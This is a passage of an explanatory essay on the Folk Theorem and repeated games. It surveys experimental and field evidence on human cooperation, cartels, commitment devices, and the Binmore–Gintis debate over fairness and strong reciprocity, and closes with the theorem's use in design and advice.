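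In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2022) had 394 students pick from a menu of ten strategies in each of 25 games. Before the students had played against another person, their average predictions of others' strategies matched the strategies chosen quite well, and those with more optimistic predictions cooperated more. Over time, students who had scored high on a survey measure of trust reacted more strongly to cooperative partners, while those with low scores reacted more strongly to uncooperative ones.

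### Does cleverness help?

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) paired people with robots and told them that the robots followed grim trigger. This removed all doubt about the partner, so people only had to weigh a gain now against losses later. They still failed to play the best reply, which is evidence that people struggle with the calculation itself and not just with guessing what others will do.

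Intelligence affects this calculation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave people a test of abstract reasoning, divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. When δ was high, both groups cooperated about equally in their first game, but with experience only the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate. When δ was low, there was no such gap. The gap appeared in games where a player has to give up an immediate gain to avoid a larger later loss.

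This is the best human evidence for the "rational enough" part of the popular claim, although it concerns how people learn to see what benefits them. Intelligence did not make people more cooperative when cooperating was not in their interest. Agreeableness raised cooperation only temporarily. Economics students, who might know the theory, do not cooperate consistently more or less than others when cooperation is an equilibrium. There is a separate dispute about whether people who cooperate act from calculation alone or also from a sense of fairness.

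### Memory

Most of these experiments put little strain on memory. In the study by Embrey and colleagues, for example, subjects could look up everything that had happened so far in the session. People have no such record in ordinary life. In *Working Memory Constrains Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), the biologists Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind tested how people play when their memory is occupied. They compared students who played without interruption with others who had to play the card-matching game Memory between rounds.

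When the game was uninterrupted, most students used strategies resembling "win-stay, lose-shift". A player following this rule repeats their last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, so they must keep track of both players' moves. When the card game occupied their memory, more students switched to a generous form of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives a defection. The most successful players in the uninterrupted game used win-stay, lose-shift with a longer memory.

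Loading people's memory made them simplify their strategies and cost some of them money, but it did not make them defect constantly. Cooperating with a single partner takes very little memory. Limited memory is a greater danger with many partners, because a person also has to remember who did what. In theory, limits on counting can even help cooperation, as Neyman showed for automata. But people easily recognise the last of eight rounds, so his mechanism does not explain why they cooperate in short games.

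### Seeing what partners do

People adapt to unreliable information better than a player following grim trigger could. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, each player's move had a 1/8 chance of turning into the opposite move, and both players saw only the result. Subjects cooperated about as much as the pooled data would predict for people who saw everything correctly. They became slower to punish and quicker to forgive. Some waited for two or three bad results in a row before retaliating, which requires more memory than grim trigger does.

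Private reports are harder to handle in theory. Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette gave subjects reports that were wrong one time in ten, with a δ of 0.9. Late in the sessions, 61% began by cooperating when the reports were private, compared with 73% when both players saw them and 65% when there were no errors. People with private reports often used a lenient grim trigger that ignored the first bad report or two.

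Other arrangements reduced cooperation more. In a study with only 16 subjects, cooperation was 68% when players learned afterwards that a bad payoff had been a random shock, and 21% when they did not. Extra information does not always help, even when it should in theory. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave players signals with correlated errors, which should have made cheating easier to detect. A substantial number of subjects used this information, but cooperation was no higher than with independent signals, because people who received independent signals were more lenient.

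Laboratory subjects also depart from theory in choosing punishments. If players could always renegotiate, agreeing to skip any punishment that hurts them both, only moderate cooperation would be possible in some games. In an experiment with such a game, subjects could send each other proposals, but they seldom chose the moderate level and instead tried for full cooperation or defected. Renegotiation may therefore affect people's behaviour less than the theory assumes.

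### Strangers

Players have the most trouble observing one another's behaviour when partners keep changing. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, put subjects into small groups and re-paired them at random in every round, with a 0.95 chance of another round. In one version, subjects saw only what their current partner did and never learned who that partner was. In theory, the threat that one defection will spread through the group can still sustain cooperation.

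Subjects cooperated at high and stable rates in groups of four, and at lower rates in groups of 14. The threat of contagion may not explain the high rates in the smaller groups, because the payoffs were so favourable that many people would have cooperated even in a single meeting. In addition, an estimated 34% of the strategies were unconditional cooperation, which involves no punishment. Another 34% were grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

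John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009) used less favourable payoffs and groups of 6 and 14. People who kept the same partner cooperated more as they gained experience. Among those who met strangers, cooperation soon fell to the level expected when people meet only once. This happened in groups of both sizes, although cooperation was a possible equilibrium. On present evidence, anonymous people rarely use the contagious punishments that theorists have devised.

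Camera and Casari also varied what people knew. Telling subjects how everyone in the group had behaved raised cooperation more when they could also see who had done what. When subjects who could see this met a new partner in the second round, 89% cooperated if that person had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62% if the person had defected. When they met the same partner again, the figures were 96% and 40%. Subjects punished defection against others, but less often than defection against themselves.

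A cheat who can leave and start again is as hard to punish as an anonymous one. Dal Bó and Fréchette report an experiment in which letting people leave for a new partner reduced cooperation. Reliable records that followed people from one partner to the next could restore it. Cooperation therefore usually falls when people cannot fully observe each other's behaviour, but much of the loss comes from not knowing whom to blame.

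### How long do cartels last?

The two construction firms have real counterparts in cartels, groups of firms that secretly or openly agree to keep prices high. Cartel members are experienced, have a lot at stake and can often afford advisers, so they should come closer to the model than students do. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviews studies in which the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed in less than a year, others lasted five to ten years, and some survived for decades.

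The Folk Theorem allows for both extremes, but its usual explanation of why agreements fail has less support. Cheating and poor monitoring did end some cartels, but price wars often arose from disputes about how to share the profits. According to Levenstein and Suslow, the biggest problems were new firms entering the market and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed. A simple repeated game rules out both problems by fixing the players and the payoffs.

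To deal with these problems, successful cartels built organisations, collected information on members' sales and set up procedures for adjusting the terms. In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that plans for compensating members who had sold less than their share made cartels last longer, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may not cause the break-ups, since cartels in trouble have more to retaliate against. But the result fits the laboratory finding that people who cannot be sure what happened do better to be lenient.

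The study also offers rare field evidence on patience. Cartels broke up sooner when their members' own discount rates were higher, for example because of financial difficulty, but general interest rates had no clear effect. All such evidence is biased towards cartels that were legal or that the authorities caught. Undiscovered cartels may last longer or collapse sooner.

### Preferences that change as the moment approaches

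People seem furthest from meeting the condition of self-modification. They cannot rewrite their preferences at will, and their preferences often change when they do not want them to.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied why people abandon their own plans as time passes. A person who discounts each further day by the same factor never has reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. Experiments with people and animals better fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a common formula, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

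Suppose k is 1 and someone must choose between £50 in ten days and £80 in twelve. The £50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £80 is worth 80/13, or about 6.2, so the person plans to wait. On the tenth day, the £50 is worth 50 and the £80 only 80/3, or about 27, so the person takes the £50 instead. With a constant discount factor, the ratio between the two values would have stayed the same, and so would the person's preference.

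Such a bias towards the present makes cooperation harder. Suppose that each firm multiplies all its future payoffs by an extra factor β, below 1, on top of the usual δ. Grim trigger then sustains high bids only if

3 + 3βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + βδ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + β). Without the bias, β is 1 and the threshold is 1/2, as before. If β is 1/2, it rises to 2/3, so the firms need to expect three rounds instead of two.

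### Tying one's own hands

People who foresee such reversals can restrict their later choices. A person who expects to sleep through the alarm can put it on the other side of the room. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested whether people wanted to restrict access to their savings. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only attraction.

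Of those offered the account, 202 people, or 28%, opened one. After a year, savings in the group that received the offer, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. Women whose survey answers showed a bias towards the present were more likely to open an account. Some people, then, know that they will be tempted and will give up some flexibility to guard against it.

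Later studies are less encouraging. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted, and the offer raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points. In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) let Filipino savers choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of those who signed up broke the plan and paid the penalty, and many of them would have been better off not signing up.

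People can also choose commitment partly out of confusion. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too seldom. Many accepted and went more often. But about half of those who accepted also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often, and the same person is unlikely to need both.

These devices work for savings and exercise, but none of them binds one person to cooperate with another. Legal contracts do that, but they need courts. The popular claim requires agents to bind themselves to each other and prove they have done so, which is much harder than locking away their own savings.

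### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people already have such an ability without having chosen it. Suppose a thief is considering stealing a $200 briefcase, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. An owner who weighs only the money would not press charges, and a thief who knows this has no reason to hold back. But if the owner is known to become furious and press charges whatever it costs, the thief will leave the briefcase alone. Anger makes the threat of prosecution believable, and guilt can make a promise believable in the same way.

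For this to work, others must be able to recognise the emotion, and it must be hard to fake. Frank points to signs such as blushing and facial expressions, which people control poorly. This answers a problem in Gauthier's theory, which was how constrained maximisers could identify each other. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the idea by letting small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The subjects then predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance. Because they could also make promises during the conversation, it is unclear whether they were judging character or relying on those promises.

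Emotions therefore partly substitute for a readable program, so departing from cool calculation can increase cooperation. But people don't choose their temper to suit each game. The anger that deters someone from stealing a briefcase can also motivate the revenge that Herrmann and colleagues observed against generous players.

### Does keeping a resolution count?

People who debate decision theory online have disagreed about whether human beings can modify themselves. One side holds that anyone can resolve not to give in to threats without modifying themselves, and that people already disposed to refuse would have to change to start negotiating on the basis of a theory. The other side points to smokers who sincerely resolve to quit but don't. If they have to find a way to prevent their future selves from smoking, keeping the resolution does require them to change themselves.

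Each side is right about some people. Someone who already refuses to yield to threats does not need to change, but someone who wants to refuse and keeps yielding does. For cooperation, it matters more whether making the resolution changes what the person later does, and whether anyone else can tell. A resolution that a person can drop without penalty gives others no more reason for trust than Gauthier's revocable disposition did.

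*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online essay, describes the psychiatrist George Ainslie's view of willpower as a bargain between a person's present and future selves. On this view, someone who has resisted temptation many times can expect to resist it again, but one lapse weakens that expectation. Smoking a single cigarette then makes all later abstinence less likely, in addition to the direct harm it does. This penalty for breaking a resolution makes the bargain resemble grim trigger played against oneself.

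It also has grim trigger's weakness, because a person with a history of lapses expects more of them and so has little reason to resist today. One character in the essay stays up late working because he does not believe he would work well tomorrow if he went to bed early. The essay also suggests that many people avoid such calculations by treating the resolution as part of who they are, as a recovering alcoholic may do with sobriety.

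People can therefore change themselves only slowly and partly, and they can usually reverse the change. This makes it harder for them to cooperate when they meet only once and have no future dealings to keep them honest. But it also protects them from some of the harm that perfect commitment can do. In the race to claim 5 units out of 6, the agents lost everything when neither could back down, whereas most people can still back down from a foolish threat.

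## Does the Folk Theorem explain human cooperation?

People in experiments often use the threats that the theory describes, but this does not show that threats explain why people cooperate so widely. The game theorist Ken Binmore believes that self-interest in repeated games explains most human cooperation. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that this explanation fails outside very small groups, and that many people cooperate and punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off.

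### Habits from a longer game

More than half of the people who play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for the first time cooperate, although they have no future dealings to protect. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, suggests that the experiment prompts them to follow a social norm from everyday life, where they do meet the same people again. On this account, the norm is an equilibrium of those repeated dealings and does not fit the one-shot game in the laboratory.

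Binmore's main example comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who asked members of the Orma, an East African people, to play a public goods game. Each player could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the Swahili word for village collections that pay for projects such as schools. Villagers penalise people who do not contribute to a real harambee. Ensminger's game had no penalties, but players gave generously, and she suggested that they did so because it resembled a harambee.

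If this is right, people should cooperate less as they learn how the laboratory game differs from ordinary life. Binmore cites surveys showing that about 90% of subjects eventually contribute nothing to public goods when they face new partners each time. Although these subjects play the same game many times, this is not a repeated game in the Folk Theorem's sense, because they never expect to meet the same partners again.

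Learning doesn't have this effect in every game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Responders often turn down small offers, and playing ten rounds or so hardly changes this. Binmore replies that any division can be a Nash equilibrium. If a responder will refuse anything below £4 out of £10, the proposer does best to offer £4, and the responder then never has to refuse. But a responder offered £1 would lose £1 by refusing it. In this defence, Binmore therefore gives up Selten's requirement that people would want to carry out their threats.

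### Fairness as a way of choosing

The Folk Theorem shows that repeated games can have many equilibria, and in *Natural Justice* (2005) Binmore asks how people settle on the same one. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he answers that a sense of fairness evolved to solve this problem. For example, guests at a polite dinner can share a scarce dish without discussion because they have much the same idea of a fair share.

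He bases his account of fairness on the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls thought that people have a duty to keep to rules chosen in this way. Binmore replies that nobody could have enforced such a duty among our distant ancestors, so a fairness rule could survive only if nobody had a reason to break it. He argues that this favours a rule under which people's gains from cooperation are proportional to weights that their society gives them:

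A's gain / A's weight = B's gain / B's weight.

In the bidding game, the firms' gains are what they earn above the 1 each would get in a price war. If their weights are equal, the best arrangement that follows the rule is for both to bid high in every round and earn 3 each. If B's weight is twice A's, the firms can both bid high in three rounds out of four and let B undercut A in the fourth. A then averages 2.25 and B averages 3.5, for gains of 1.25 and 2.5. Both arrangements are equilibria for patient firms, and the weights determine which one they choose.

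Binmore suggests that these weights began as degrees of kinship within families and that culture later extended them to strangers. They therefore differ between societies. He also expects them to change until the result matches Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. In this example that solution gives each person 3, so B's privilege should eventually disappear.

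As evidence, Binmore points out that the hunter-gatherer societies anthropologists have studied tolerated no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. This fits his theory, but it does not show that people used anything like the original position. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, adds that most societies between the hunter-gatherers and the modern era accepted great inequality. He suggests this may be partly because slaves, unlike hunter-gatherers, could not leave an arrangement that treated them badly.

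### What happens when the group grows

Gintis (2006) replied directly to the book in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*. He calls its reliance on the Folk Theorem a mistake because the equilibria are unstable when there are several players. Bowles and Gintis (2007) develop the case further in *Cooperation*. They accept that repetition can support cooperation between two people but doubt that the explanation extends to larger groups.

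One difficulty is that mistakes become more frequent as a group grows. Suppose each member intends to contribute to a common project but fails by accident 5% of the time. Someone will fail in about 10% of rounds in a pair, and in about 64% of rounds in a group of 20. If the members respond to any failure by withdrawing their own contributions, they will spend much of their time punishing one another for accidents. The threat also becomes weaker, because cheating deliberately raises the chance of punishment only from 64% to 100%.

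Bowles and Gintis report a computer simulation in which contributing produced twice as much as it cost, the combined discount factor was 0.96 and the error rate was 4%. Fewer than half of the members contributed in groups of four, and fewer than 20% did in groups of six. This is a strong objection to using the Folk Theorem to explain cooperation in groups that can punish only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone. Groups that can identify and penalise individuals, like the Quebec maple syrup cartel, can avoid much of the problem.

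To punish cheats by refusing to help them, group members need reliable information about individuals, including whether someone who refused to help was punishing a cheat. Gossip could spread this information, but Bowles and Gintis point out that self-interested people have no general reason to gossip honestly. They may gain by lying, and they don't care if a false report harms someone else.

Bowles and Gintis also doubt that groups with strict rules would keep them. Suppose several firms each have 20 employees who cooperate until too many of them seem to be shirking. The table shows how often each rule interrupts cooperation when employees fail by accident 5% of the time.

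| Failures overlooked per round | Chance of an interruption if nobody cheats | Chance if one employee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% |
| 1 | 26% | 62% |
| 2 | 8% | 25% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% |

A firm that overlooks one failure does better than a firm that overlooks none, and a firm that overlooks two does better still, as long as its employees don't take advantage. If firms copy whichever rival is most profitable, their rules become steadily more lenient, until cheating is almost safe. This process may not reverse even when employees notice and profits fall. In a model by Gintis, strict groups reduce the number of habitual cheats who might move elsewhere. Lenient groups share this benefit without enforcing strict rules themselves, so leniency keeps spreading and cooperation declines.

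Finally, even a stable equilibrium doesn't help people who don't know which one the others are following. Bowles and Gintis compare this with an older gap in economics, where theories of perfect markets relied on an imaginary auctioneer to find the right prices before anyone traded. The players in a repeated game need something like a choreographer to teach them their complicated strategies, and the theory doesn't provide one. Binmore's norms are meant to do this job, so the two sides agree on the problem but disagree about whether self-interest alone would keep such norms in force.

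### Cooperating and punishing at a loss

Bowles and Gintis propose strong reciprocity as an alternative, a disposition to cooperate with cooperators and punish cheats even when this leaves one worse off overall. Tit-for-tat is a form of weak reciprocity, because a player uses it to benefit from future cooperation.

A few strong reciprocators can change how everyone else behaves. Suppose ten people can each contribute to a project at a net cost of 5, and two of them are strong reciprocators who will each pay 1 to take 3 from anyone who doesn't contribute. A selfish member would save 5 by not contributing but lose 6 in fines, so contributing is the better choice. One strong reciprocator would not be enough, because the fine would be only 3. The threat is believable even if the group has no long future together, and someone who fails to contribute by accident is fined without stopping the others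 from cooperating.

Group members who contribute but never punish earn more than strong reciprocators do, but Bowles and Gintis argue that strong reciprocity can still spread if people who have it interact with one another more often than chance would predict. This could happen if groups expel cheats, few people move between groups, or members learn the same customs. In models of this kind, cooperation survives in groups at least ten times as large as those in the repeated-game models. Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008), in *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, add that people take pleasure in behaving ethically, so they need not do it for personal gain.

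### Binmore's reply

Binmore thinks most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and a few will make large ones. But he argues that a small amount of such behaviour is enough to produce the experimental results that Gintis cites.

In one of these experiments, employers could offer workers more than the going wage, and workers could respond by working harder or simply take the money. Many worked harder. But Binmore points out that workers made the least effort possible in 16 of the 26 final rounds in which they could have repaid an employer. To explain this pattern, he describes a model in which eight employers and nine workers are paired anonymously in every round.

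- If the wage is low, the employer and the worker each get 0.1.
- If the wage is high and the worker works hard, each gets 0.9.
- If the wage is high and the worker shirks, the worker gets 1 and the employer gets nothing.

Each person has a one in eight chance of being a reciprocator, who offers high wages or works hard until they see someone else fail to do so. Everyone else is selfish. Selfish workers shirk in the last round, but offering a high wage still earns an employer 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 on average, slightly more than 0.1.

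In the round before that, a worker can gain 0.1 by shirking. The cheated employer will then offer a low wage in the last round. The worker has a one in nine chance of getting that job, which would pay 0.1 instead of the 1 available from shirking elsewhere. The average loss is therefore 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, the same as the gain. Shirking earlier costs the worker more, because all the employers see the low offer and stop offering high wages. Selfish workers can therefore do no better than to work hard until the last round.

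Seabright uses similar reasoning to argue that reciprocity is important. If a few genuine reciprocators can persuade everyone else to cooperate, an explanation that leaves them out is missing something essential. Binmore and his critics disagree less on this point than their rhetoric suggests. They agree that a small minority can have a large effect, but disagree about how many such people there are and how much they will sacrifice.

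Binmore also argues that Gintis's standard of stability is too strict, because no single strategy in an endlessly repeated game can meet it. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, for example, people who always cooperate earn just as much, so they can become more common by chance. Binmore expects populations to drift for long periods between equilibria with equal payoffs. His criticism of the standard is fair, but it doesn't show that cooperation will last, because defectors can exploit a population in which enough people always cooperate.

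Binmore suggests that enforcing norms need not be a burden, since his neighbours in a small village enjoyed keeping an eye on him. Villagers can begin with mild disapproval and increase it gradually, and anyone who treats an outcast as a friend risks becoming an outcast too. This is plausible for a village, but it doesn't explain cooperation among strangers in a city.

Seabright doubts that the Folk Theorem applies even to hunter-gatherers. They often split up to search for food, and someone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. He argues that Binmore therefore faces a dilemma. If people could watch one another closely enough to deter selfish cheats, they could also have met and bargained over how to share, and would not have needed a sense of fairness. If they could not watch one another that closely, selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone. Binmore replies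 that a sense of fairness evolved before language, when our ancestors could not yet negotiate. That answers the objection about bargaining but not the one about cheating when alone.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

Strong reciprocity faces its own problem with evidence. In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that subjects in experiments will pay to punish free riders, but argues that the experiments measure a psychological tendency and don't show that costly punishment sustains cooperation in ordinary life. He finds no evidence that people in the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation in this way. Historical studies suggest that communities more often create institutions that coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome.

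This weakens the claim that strong reciprocators hold societies together by punishing cheats at their own expense. It counts less against the idea that people cooperate without expecting a reward, and Guala says the two behaviours may have different causes. Anthropologists would also find few traces of a threat that people rarely had to carry out.

Bowles and Gintis agree that institutions matter. Courts turn private accusations into public findings, and a police officer's uniform shows onlookers that the use of force is a punishment rather than another offence. These arrangements supply the information and coordination that the simple model lacks. But people have to fund them and prevent corruption, and that cooperation also needs explaining.

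### Could any behaviour refute it?

A different criticism is that the Folk Theorem can't explain cooperation because it is compatible with almost anything. The economist Franklin Fisher complained in 1989 that, roughly, any outcome that seems sensible can turn out to be an equilibrium. Seth Frey, who studies how people learn in games, quotes Fisher in *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant*, a post on the blog Enfascination, and argues that whatever researchers observe, a game theorist can reply that the theorem allowed for it. He concludes that the theorem may be good logic but has nothing to offer the study of human behaviour.

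Frey is right that no observation can refute the theorem, but the same is true of any mathematical theorem. Observations can, however, refute the claim that a particular group meets the theorem's conditions and is playing a particular equilibrium. Models based on repeated games also make testable predictions. One is that cooperation should become more common as δ rises, which the experiments largely confirmed. But the theorem itself does not predict how much people will cooperate once δ is high enough. Frey's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who observes cooperation and simply cites the theorem as the explanation.

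Eric Maskin, who proved one of the best-known versions of the theorem with Drew Fudenberg, calls the theory of repeated games "practically unfalsifiable". However, his *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2009) shows how one further assumption can narrow the theory's predictions. Suppose the two firms bid high and low in alternate rounds, and bid low forever if either breaks the pattern. Each firm averages 2, and if nobody makes mistakes, no other strategy can do better in a population of firms that bid this way.

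Now suppose firms occasionally bid wrongly. A mutant strategy could follow the same pattern but bid high once after a mistake, as a signal, and keep bidding high if the other firm does too. Against an ordinary firm, the signal fails and both earn 1 a round, as they would have anyway, except in the round of the signal. But two mutants recognise each other's signal and earn 3 a round, so the mutant strategy spreads. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that when mistakes are rare and players are patient, any evolutionarily stable strategy in a Prisoner's Dilemma must be almost fully cooperative.

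This is a definite prediction, and much narrower than the Folk Theorem's. But the proof covers only two-player games in which both players have the same options. The guarantee is also weaker when players prefer different outcomes. Suppose a couple want to go out together, but one prefers the ballet and the other the boxing. Each gets 2 if they go together to the one they prefer, and 1 if they go together to the other. Taking turns would give each an average of 1.5, but evolutionary stability guarantees each only about 1.

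Critics make a similar charge against theories based on unselfish preferences. *Altruism and morality* (2025), an article in a collection honouring Gintis, criticises his view that people maximise utility even when they care about others. If someone chooses $4 over $5, a theorist can always say that the person enjoys losing or likes to see others win. Gintis himself wrote, with Dirk Helbing, that the model "expresses but does not explain" people's preferences. The article argues that a better theory would explain what moves people to act morally and how those motives evolved.

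Binmore similarly asks whether a utility function fitted to one game can predict behaviour in another, and claims that unselfish preferences have failed this test. His own theory needs an equally strict test, because he could explain early cooperation as a habit from everyday life and later defection as learning. In *Economic Man*, he does make a prediction that could fail, about the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay who recently had to take up farming. He expects them to share their crops at first, as they had shared food before, until free riders undermine the custom and norms with more private property replace it.

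Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, suggests a more useful standard for both sides. Models describe imaginary systems, so they should be judged by whether they resemble real ones in the respects a researcher is trying to explain. A model can fail this test by assuming what it is meant to explain. For example, if parents in some societies prefer sons, adding that preference to their utility functions doesn't explain where the custom came from or why it lasts. Similarly, a model that assumes a taste for fairness needs a separate account of why people have it.

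### When groups settle on different customs

A third position uses the many equilibria of repeated games as part of the explanation. Different groups settle on different customs, and the groups with better customs tend to grow or attract imitators. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed this idea. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, defends it against the rival theory that people evolved a general tendency to cooperate because their ancestors usually met the same people again.

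Supporters of the rival theory had simulated 500 agents who were unsure whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when they had strong evidence that they would not meet again, but they could choose only between tit-for-tat and constant defection. Matthew Zefferman reran the simulation under all 750 of its original combinations of conditions and allowed other strategies to compete. The amount of cooperation in single meetings then varied widely and in some cases almost vanished.

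Other strategies can together drive out tit-for-tat. Suppose a population of firms playing tit-for-tat meets a few "suspicious" firms, which do the same but begin with a low bid. The two kinds of firm retaliate against each other endlessly, and the tit-for-tat firm averages 2.5. A more forgiving firm, which retaliates only after two low bids in a row, averages 3 against a suspicious firm, so forgiving firms become more common. Suspicious firms then become more common too, because they can undercut forgiving firms once without punishment. With only these three strategies and a δ of 0.9, the population settles at about 89% forgiving firms and 11% suspicious ones, and tit-for-tat disappears.

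Since no strategy is best everywhere, Zefferman argues that people benefit from learning and following local norms. This is also why differences between groups can last. In the bidding game with δ = 0.9, a newcomer does best to play grim trigger in a town where everyone else does, and to bid low in a town where everyone bids low, so each town keeps its custom. If the poorer town then copies the richer one, or loses people to it, high bidding spreads without anyone sacrificing anything.

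This explanation fits Binmore's account of norms well, since he too expects societies to arrive at different equilibria. It also avoids the main difficulty with strong reciprocity, because people who maintain a good custom do not earn less than their neighbours in the same group. But competition between groups works only if the groups stay distinct. Guala notes that this requires fairly stable groups that take in few people with different habits.

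Imitation does not always favour cooperation either. In Gintis's model, groups also copied their more successful neighbours, but became less cooperative because each group could benefit from the others' strictness without being strict itself.

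## Can a model of ideal agents tell real people what to do?

Binmore and his critics disagree about whether the repeated-game model explains how people behave. Even a model that explains behaviour badly can be a source of good advice, just as the rules of long division are right even though people make mistakes in applying them. But unlike the best way to divide, a player's best move in a game usually depends on what the others do, which makes advice harder to separate from description.

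### Describing, judging and advising

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory succeeds if it fits the choices people make. A normative theory succeeds if it gives an acceptable account of how an ideally rational agent would decide. A prescriptive theory succeeds if it helps real people decide better. The tests differ, so an argument against a theory in one role may not count against it in another.

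In one of their examples, patients, students and doctors imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Treatment A killed 10 patients in 100 at once but left 38 alive after five years. Treatment B killed nobody at once but left 26 alive after five years. When the results were given as numbers of survivors, 37% chose B, compared with 61% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. A descriptive theory has to explain this change. The usual normative theories treat it as an error, since the information is identical. A prescriptive theorist looks for a remedy, such as showing people both versions. However, people who saw both chose much as if they had seen only the deaths.

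In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) compares prescription to engineering. Many people stay with their default pension plan, for example, so an employer can help them by making a diversified plan the default. This can work without anyone becoming more rational. Baron also warns against giving people the normative model as advice. Someone who tries to calculate the best option every time may lose more in time than they gain from better choices.

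A theory's content doesn't determine whether people use it to describe behaviour or to judge it. *Norms and Descriptions* makes this point about expected utility theory, which people can use either way. The Folk Theorem specifies only which outcomes can be equilibria, so anyone who wants advice from it has to add a purpose.

### What the model offers a designer

The theorem is most useful to people who set the terms of a relationship. When no court will uphold an agreement, the threshold δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) shows when grim trigger can sustain it and which changes would help. A longer expected relationship raises δ. A credible penalty lowers the temptation payoff T. For example, if a trade association could fine a firm 1 for undercutting a high bidder, the two construction firms would need a δ of only 1/3 instead of 1/2. Better records make punishment more likely to follow cheating.

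The city, which pays more when the firms cooperate, can use the same reasoning against them. Suppose it awards a contract every month, and each firm values next month's profit at 0.95 of this month's (δ = 0.95). A firm then prefers grim trigger to constant low bids if it thinks the other is even 3% likely to follow grim trigger too. If the city awards a whole year's work at once, δ falls to 0.95¹², or about 0.54. High bids are still an equilibrium, but each firm now needs to be about 74% confident that the other will follow grim trigger. In the pooled laboratory experiments, few people started by cooperating when they needed to be more than 50% confident in the other player.

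Bell and colleagues call this kind of purpose "macro-prescriptive" and note that modellers often leave it unstated. The model does not include the person who rewrites the rules or that person's aims, so the calculation is equally useful to a cartel's organiser and to the official trying to break the cartel up.

### A test without goodwill

The model can also serve as a severe test of other people's proposals. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes this case in *In Defense of Selfish Rationalism* (2010), though he concedes that selfish rationality explains large areas of behaviour poorly and that game theorists assume people have absurd mental powers. He argues that a reform that works among selfish people does not depend on anyone's good nature, so it is likely to work under many other conditions. A reform that fails the test may still succeed, because people are often fair and sociable.

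Farrell applies the same test to economists who explain institutions by their efficiency. A selfish party with enough power will prefer a large share of a small total to a small share of a large one, so selfishness gives no general reason to expect efficient institutions. But the test does not rule out trade without courts, since merchants can rely on reputation.

Testing a proposal against selfish agents is less severe than it looks, because people can have worse motives than selfishness. One commenter on the post pointed out that selfish rational agents hold no ancient ethnic hatreds and let bygones be bygones. A rule that lets members of a group fine one another seems harmless if everyone is selfish, since nobody gains by paying to fine a generous member. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, some people paid to do so anyway. The standard model also leaves out accidents. A designer should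 therefore test a proposal against spite and error as well as greed.

### What should one player do?

It is harder to advise a player than a designer. Game Theory 101's *Repeated Games and the Prediction Problem* points out that if players are patient enough, any finite sequence of outcomes can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose A bids high while B undercuts it for the first n rounds, then both bid high for ever, and any departure starts a permanent price war. A earns nothing for the first n rounds and 3 a round after that, so it accepts this if 3δⁿ is at least 1. A will accept up to ten rounds of being undercut at a δ of 0.9, and up to 109 at 0.99. "Play your part in an equilibrium" could therefore mean bidding high at once, bidding low for ever or letting a rival exploit you for years.

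Game Theory 101 treats this mainly as a problem for prediction, but it is also a problem for recommendation, because someone deciding which equilibrium to play needs evidence about what the other player expects.

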